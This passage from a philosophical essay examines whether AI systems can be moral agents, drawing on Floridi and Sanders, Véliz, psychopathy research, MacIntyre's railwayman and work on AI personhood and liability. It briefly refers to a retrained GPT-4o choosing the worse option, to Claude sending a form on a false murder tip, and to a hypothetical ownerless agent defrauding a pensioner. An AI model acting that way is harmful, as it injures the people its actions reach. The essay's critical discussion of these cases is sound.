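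The criteria also seem to count too many things as moral agents. Over several winters, a strain of influenza reacts to its hosts, mutates without prompting, and changes how it gets past their immunity. It also kills people, but few of us would call it an evil agent. Floridi and Sanders could object that a strain is a population and not a single agent, but they count a company as a single agent.

### Causing harm and deserving blame

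Floridi and Sanders do not think computers should be blamed for what they do. They call an agent *accountable* for an act if it is the source of the good or evil done, and *responsible* only if it also had the right sort of intentions, which would make praise or blame appropriate. A dog that finds a child under a collapsed building is the source of something very good, although it thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus was the source of evil when he killed his father and married his mother, but Floridi and Sanders don't hold him responsible because he had done his best to avoid both.

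They measure a machine's goodness by a threshold:

T(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t

The x's are facts an observer can record about the agent's conduct, T combines them into one number, and t is the highest value of T that people will tolerate. For an email filter, T might be the share of messages it puts in the wrong folder. If t is 1 per cent, a filter that misplaces 8 messages in 1,000 is good and one that misplaces 15 is bad.

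The difficulty is choosing T. If T is the share of patients who wait more than four hours, the program that left the grey-faced man in the waiting room may be a good agent. Floridi and Sanders say that people use their ethical judgment to set the tolerance. A machine without moral understanding can therefore be good by this measure, but only if someone with enough moral understanding chose the right measure.

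When a machine exceeds the threshold, they suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, depending on how bad it is. They don't regard this as punishment, just as people who build up a river's banks after a flood don't think the river deserved it.

### Moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that a moral agent must be able to feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity and betraying their friends, with no warmth in the first case and no guilt in the second. She thinks algorithms are already a little like this. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

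1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and can answer to others for what it does.
2. To treat someone's pain as a reason, an agent has to understand what it is to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain understands this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot, and it moves when you tell it that it is hurting you and ask it to move. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has no idea what hurting is like. She says that the "values" of such a system could only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, but that rule would stop it from vaccinating a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another unlisted case.

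That last point is weaker now, because language models handle unlisted exceptions fairly well and would hardly ever object to a vaccination on these grounds. The third step does not depend on what programs could do in 2021, but it is doubtful for another reason. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can understand the pain of childbirth well enough to want to relieve it, so a general acquaintance with pain is enough. But some wrongs cause no pain. A man who secretly reads his sister's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out. Even if privacy matters only to beings with feelings, it follows only that the sister must have feelings, not that whoever judges her brother must have them too.

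The fourth step is harder to assess because nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has feelings, desires or values. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms can feel, which seems fair. She accepts that robots might one day have desires and values, probably with bodies something like ours.

Véliz also rejects the distinction between accountability and responsibility. In her view, identifying someone as a moral agent just means regarding them as an appropriate target of praise or blame. Much of this disagreement is about words, since she agrees with Floridi and Sanders that programs cause harm and that blaming them for it makes no sense. This leaves a practical worry that if people call a program a moral agent, they will blame the program and forget about its designers. That would be a good reason to use the term carefully, but it has no bearing on whether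 machines can feel.

### Responding to reasons

On a widely held account, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a person's responsibility depends partly on how she would have behaved in other circumstances. If a nurse who gives a patient penicillin would have stopped on learning that he was allergic to it, her way of making decisions responds to reasons. A man who steals from a compulsion so strong that he would do it in front of a policeman, whatever was at stake, is not responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can make sense of, and to be capable of acting on them. She need not always act on them, because otherwise nobody could be blamed for failing to.

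As stated so far, this condition requires no feelings, so a machine could satisfy it in principle. Véliz disagrees because she thinks people can only program an algorithm, never persuade it. Her examples include programs that find poor people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans and try to sell them nearly worthless degrees. Those programs cannot wonder whether this is wrong or look for a more ethical job. But a language model may refuse to write an advertisement for such a degree and explain why. If the user then says the advertisement is for a class on spotting fraud, the model may agree to write it.

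Models also change their answers for irrelevant reasons, such as the order in which a question lists two stories. People do this too, and the account doesn't require perfection. Still, answers that depend heavily on the order of the stories would be hard to interpret as responses to moral reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the person's way of making decisions be her own. People achieve this as they grow up, partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets for other people's anger and gratitude. A chatbot can write that it accepts the blame, but it is unclear whether it really accepts anything, especially if its developer can retrain it next week. Véliz would add that a reason has to matter to an agent. So a machine could respond to reasons in the sense that engineers can test, and today's models partly do. Whether a machine could meet the fuller requirements is as uncertain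 as whether it could care about anything.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths may be a human example of intelligence without moral understanding. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong lists traits such as superficial charm, constant lying and a grand opinion of themselves. They also seem to feel little remorse. Many have ordinary intelligence, so if they don't understand why cruelty is wrong, how we treat them might help us decide how to treat a machine with the same deficiency.

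The psychologist James Blair (1995) tested this in British secure hospitals, comparing ten psychopaths with ten other patients. He told them about children who hurt someone, such as by hitting another child, and children who only broke a convention, such as a boy wearing a skirt. He asked how serious each act was and whether it would be all right if an authority such as a teacher allowed it. Even three-year-olds tend to say that a teacher can allow talking in class but can't make it all right to pull someone's hair.

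The other patients made this distinction but the psychopaths did not, according to the summary of the study in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2011). The psychopaths judged hitting much as the others did, and were unusually severe about wearing a skirt. This was the opposite of the mistake one might expect. If they had thought that all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that a teacher could permit hitting. Blair suggested that they were trying to show how reformed they were, in the hope of getting out.

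In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave a list of acts to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group outside prison. They told participants that half the acts would be wrong even without a rule against them and asked which ones, so participants gained no advantage by condemning everything. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to explain performance. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

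In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2013) argues that the new method changed the question, because Blair had asked what the patients themselves thought, whereas the later study in effect asked them to predict what normal people think. A language model could probably make such predictions, and a high score would not show that it understood why hitting is wrong. Levy also notes that prisoners with greater emotional deficits did worse, as Blair's theory would predict.

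Other studies have asked people for their own views. Koenigs and colleagues gave 24 dilemmas to 24 psychopaths and 24 other inmates of a Wisconsin prison, asking "Would you…?" The psychopaths said yes to 63 per cent of the proposed acts and the other inmates to 51 per cent. The difference was clearest for acts such as lying on a tax return. For acts of direct physical harm, only the less anxious psychopaths, a group of just twelve, differed reliably from the other inmates. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Its results suggest that people with psychopathic traits differ from others on both questions.

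None of these differences is large enough to support the popular picture of a psychopath as someone with no idea of right and wrong. Larsen quotes a review that describes the differences as "by no means robust". Psychopaths apparently know most of what other people condemn. The studies provide much less evidence about whether they grasp why, which is what Hills would call understanding.

### What follows for blame

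Levy would excuse psychopaths from much of the blame for what they do. He thinks that if someone knows an act is forbidden but doesn't appreciate what it is to distress another person, hurting her is less bad than it would be if a normal person did it. He also argues that psychopaths have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, and so don't fully grasp what it is to be a person with a life to lead. They can intend to harm someone, but in his view they cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. He compares their harming a person to the rest of us harming an animal.

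Other philosophers blame psychopaths because they don't care. A man who cheats a widow out of her savings shows contempt for her interests, whatever caused it. It also seems reasonable to hold him responsible for breaking a law that he understood, particularly if he hid the evidence. Sinnott-Armstrong prefers to treat psychopathy as a disorder of moral appreciation, even though his study did not find that psychopaths were generally unable to identify moral wrongs. A person can know that something is wrong without appreciating it, much as a smoker can know the statistics on lung cancer without taking them in.

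The theorem-proving system in the story seems to understand less about morality than most psychopaths do, since by assumption it has no grasp of why cruelty is wrong. On Levy's view, it would deserve even less blame than they do. The philosophers who blame people for contempt would have to decide whether a system that was never capable of concern can show contempt for a dog, or whether it is like a falling rock, which cannot. A machine like the retrained GPT-4o is a better candidate for blame, because it seemed to use moral distinctions to choose the worse option.

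Psychopaths are an imperfect comparison for machines. They feel pain, make plans and hate being in prison, so other people can appeal to something they care about even when appeals to conscience fail. Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, and adds that the ability to feel may not be enough either. If a machine had no feelings, blaming it might be pointless in a way that blaming a psychopath is not.

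### The railwayman and his timetable

MacIntyre thought that people learn to reason about the good within practices, and that moral agency depends on the society someone lives in. In *Social Structures and Their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999), he imagines J, a German railwayman who schedules trains. J learned early in his career that what the trains carry is none of his business. During the war they carry munitions, and later they carry Jews to extermination camps. Afterwards J says that he did not know, and that it was not his job to know.

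J did everything his role required. MacIntyre thinks a moral agent must also be able to step back from a role and judge it, as someone who would still be the same person in a different job. People learn to do this among friends, neighbours and others who ask them to justify themselves and will not accept "I was only doing the timetable" as an answer. In a society that keeps work, home and politics strictly apart, people may never have to justify themselves in this way. MacIntyre still does not entirely excuse J, because he thinks people in this position help to keep the parts of their lives separate.

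Most AI agents are designed to be in J's position. A company gives an agent a task and some rules, and would often prefer it to ignore everything else. When Claude filled in the form about the murder, it followed its rules, apparently without taking into account what the police or the victim's family would say. An agent could meet more of MacIntyre's standard if it regularly had to justify its conduct to people other than its users and owners, and if their objections could change what it did next. It would also need some standpoint of its own from which to criticise its role. A model that can adopt any standpoint on request may not have one of its own, and one supplied by a developer could look like just another role. But people also get their first standpoint from somebody else, so the fact that a developer supplied it does not settle the question.

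In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and his colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society attaches to something and can take apart and recombine as needed. On this view, people can decide whether an AI system is a person for some purpose without first finding out what it is really like inside. The theory of appropriateness likewise explained morality by what communities approve of.

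Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents to, among other things, a ship and a river. In maritime law, someone harmed by a ship can often sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is out of reach. This kind of personhood gives the ship obligations to others. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, largely because Māori communities regard it as an ancestor, and people now have obligations to the river. Leibo and colleagues think that an AI agent without an owner might need the first kind of personhood. An AI that preserved a community's connection with its own past might receive the second, if people came to feel a duty to look after it.

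This is a sensible way to think about law, because courts have never needed to believe that a ship has a conscience to hold it liable. But J's case shows the problem with it as an account of moral agency, since he fulfilled the obligations his society had given him. Leibo and colleagues could reply that a better society would have added an obligation to find out what was on the trains. That is true, but someone had to notice that this obligation was missing, and a community in which everyone only fulfilled the existing obligations would never add it.

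### Who answers for the harm

Some arrangement of this kind is needed because of the "responsibility gap", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* takes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that the less people can control a machine, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Floridi and Sanders add that even ordinary software is the work of many people, including managers, testers and the makers of ready-made parts, so it may be impossible to find one person at fault.

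The false tip leaves only a small gap in responsibility. Anthropic chose the exercise and wrote the rules that left Claude free to send the form. The company should have been more careful, whether or not Claude understands murder. It can be held responsible even if it could not predict exactly what Claude would do, because people can answer for choosing to release something unpredictable. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, even though the keeper did not design the animal and does not know when it will bite.

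Responsibility is easiest to assign when a program can't change itself. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, gives the designer full responsibility for such a program. It then considers whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so independent that the designer is no longer responsible. The comparison with the tiger suggests that the designer could still be liable for releasing such an agent.

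In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI experts at the Vatican against treating machines as persons. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He said that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave people who had suffered harm facing "a faceless entity". He wanted clear ways to hold people accountable, and remedies for those harmed. Beyond these practical reasons, he writes in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his encyclical, that AI systems have no moral conscience because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences.

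The best reply is the case of an agent with no owner. Suppose someone releases an AI agent that rents its own computers, pays for them with money it earns online, and goes on trading for years after its maker has died. If it defrauds a pensioner, calling it a tool doesn't help her, because it no longer belongs to anyone. If the law treated the agent as it treats a ship, a court could seize its money and shut it down. Leibo and colleagues stress that a legal person has to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it and hold it to its obligations, just as a company must have a registration and someone who can receive a lawsuit. Registration and compulsory insurance would make an agent much less faceless. The law could impose these obligations without giving the agent any rights, which answers part of the pope's concern.

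Companies also show why Leo is worried about legal personhood. Their owners usually risk only what they have invested, so a business could put its most dangerous agent in a subsidiary with no money. To prevent this, a law would have to keep an agent's makers and users liable whenever they can be found, and use the agent's own money only to cover any shortfall.

Even so, the pensioner would want more than money. She might want someone to explain why it happened and try to stop it happening to anyone else. Insurance can't do that, and an apology written by a system that doesn't understand what it did would probably make things worse. A law could require every registered agent to have a named person who must answer her questions, though that person would need enough control over the agent to act on the answers.
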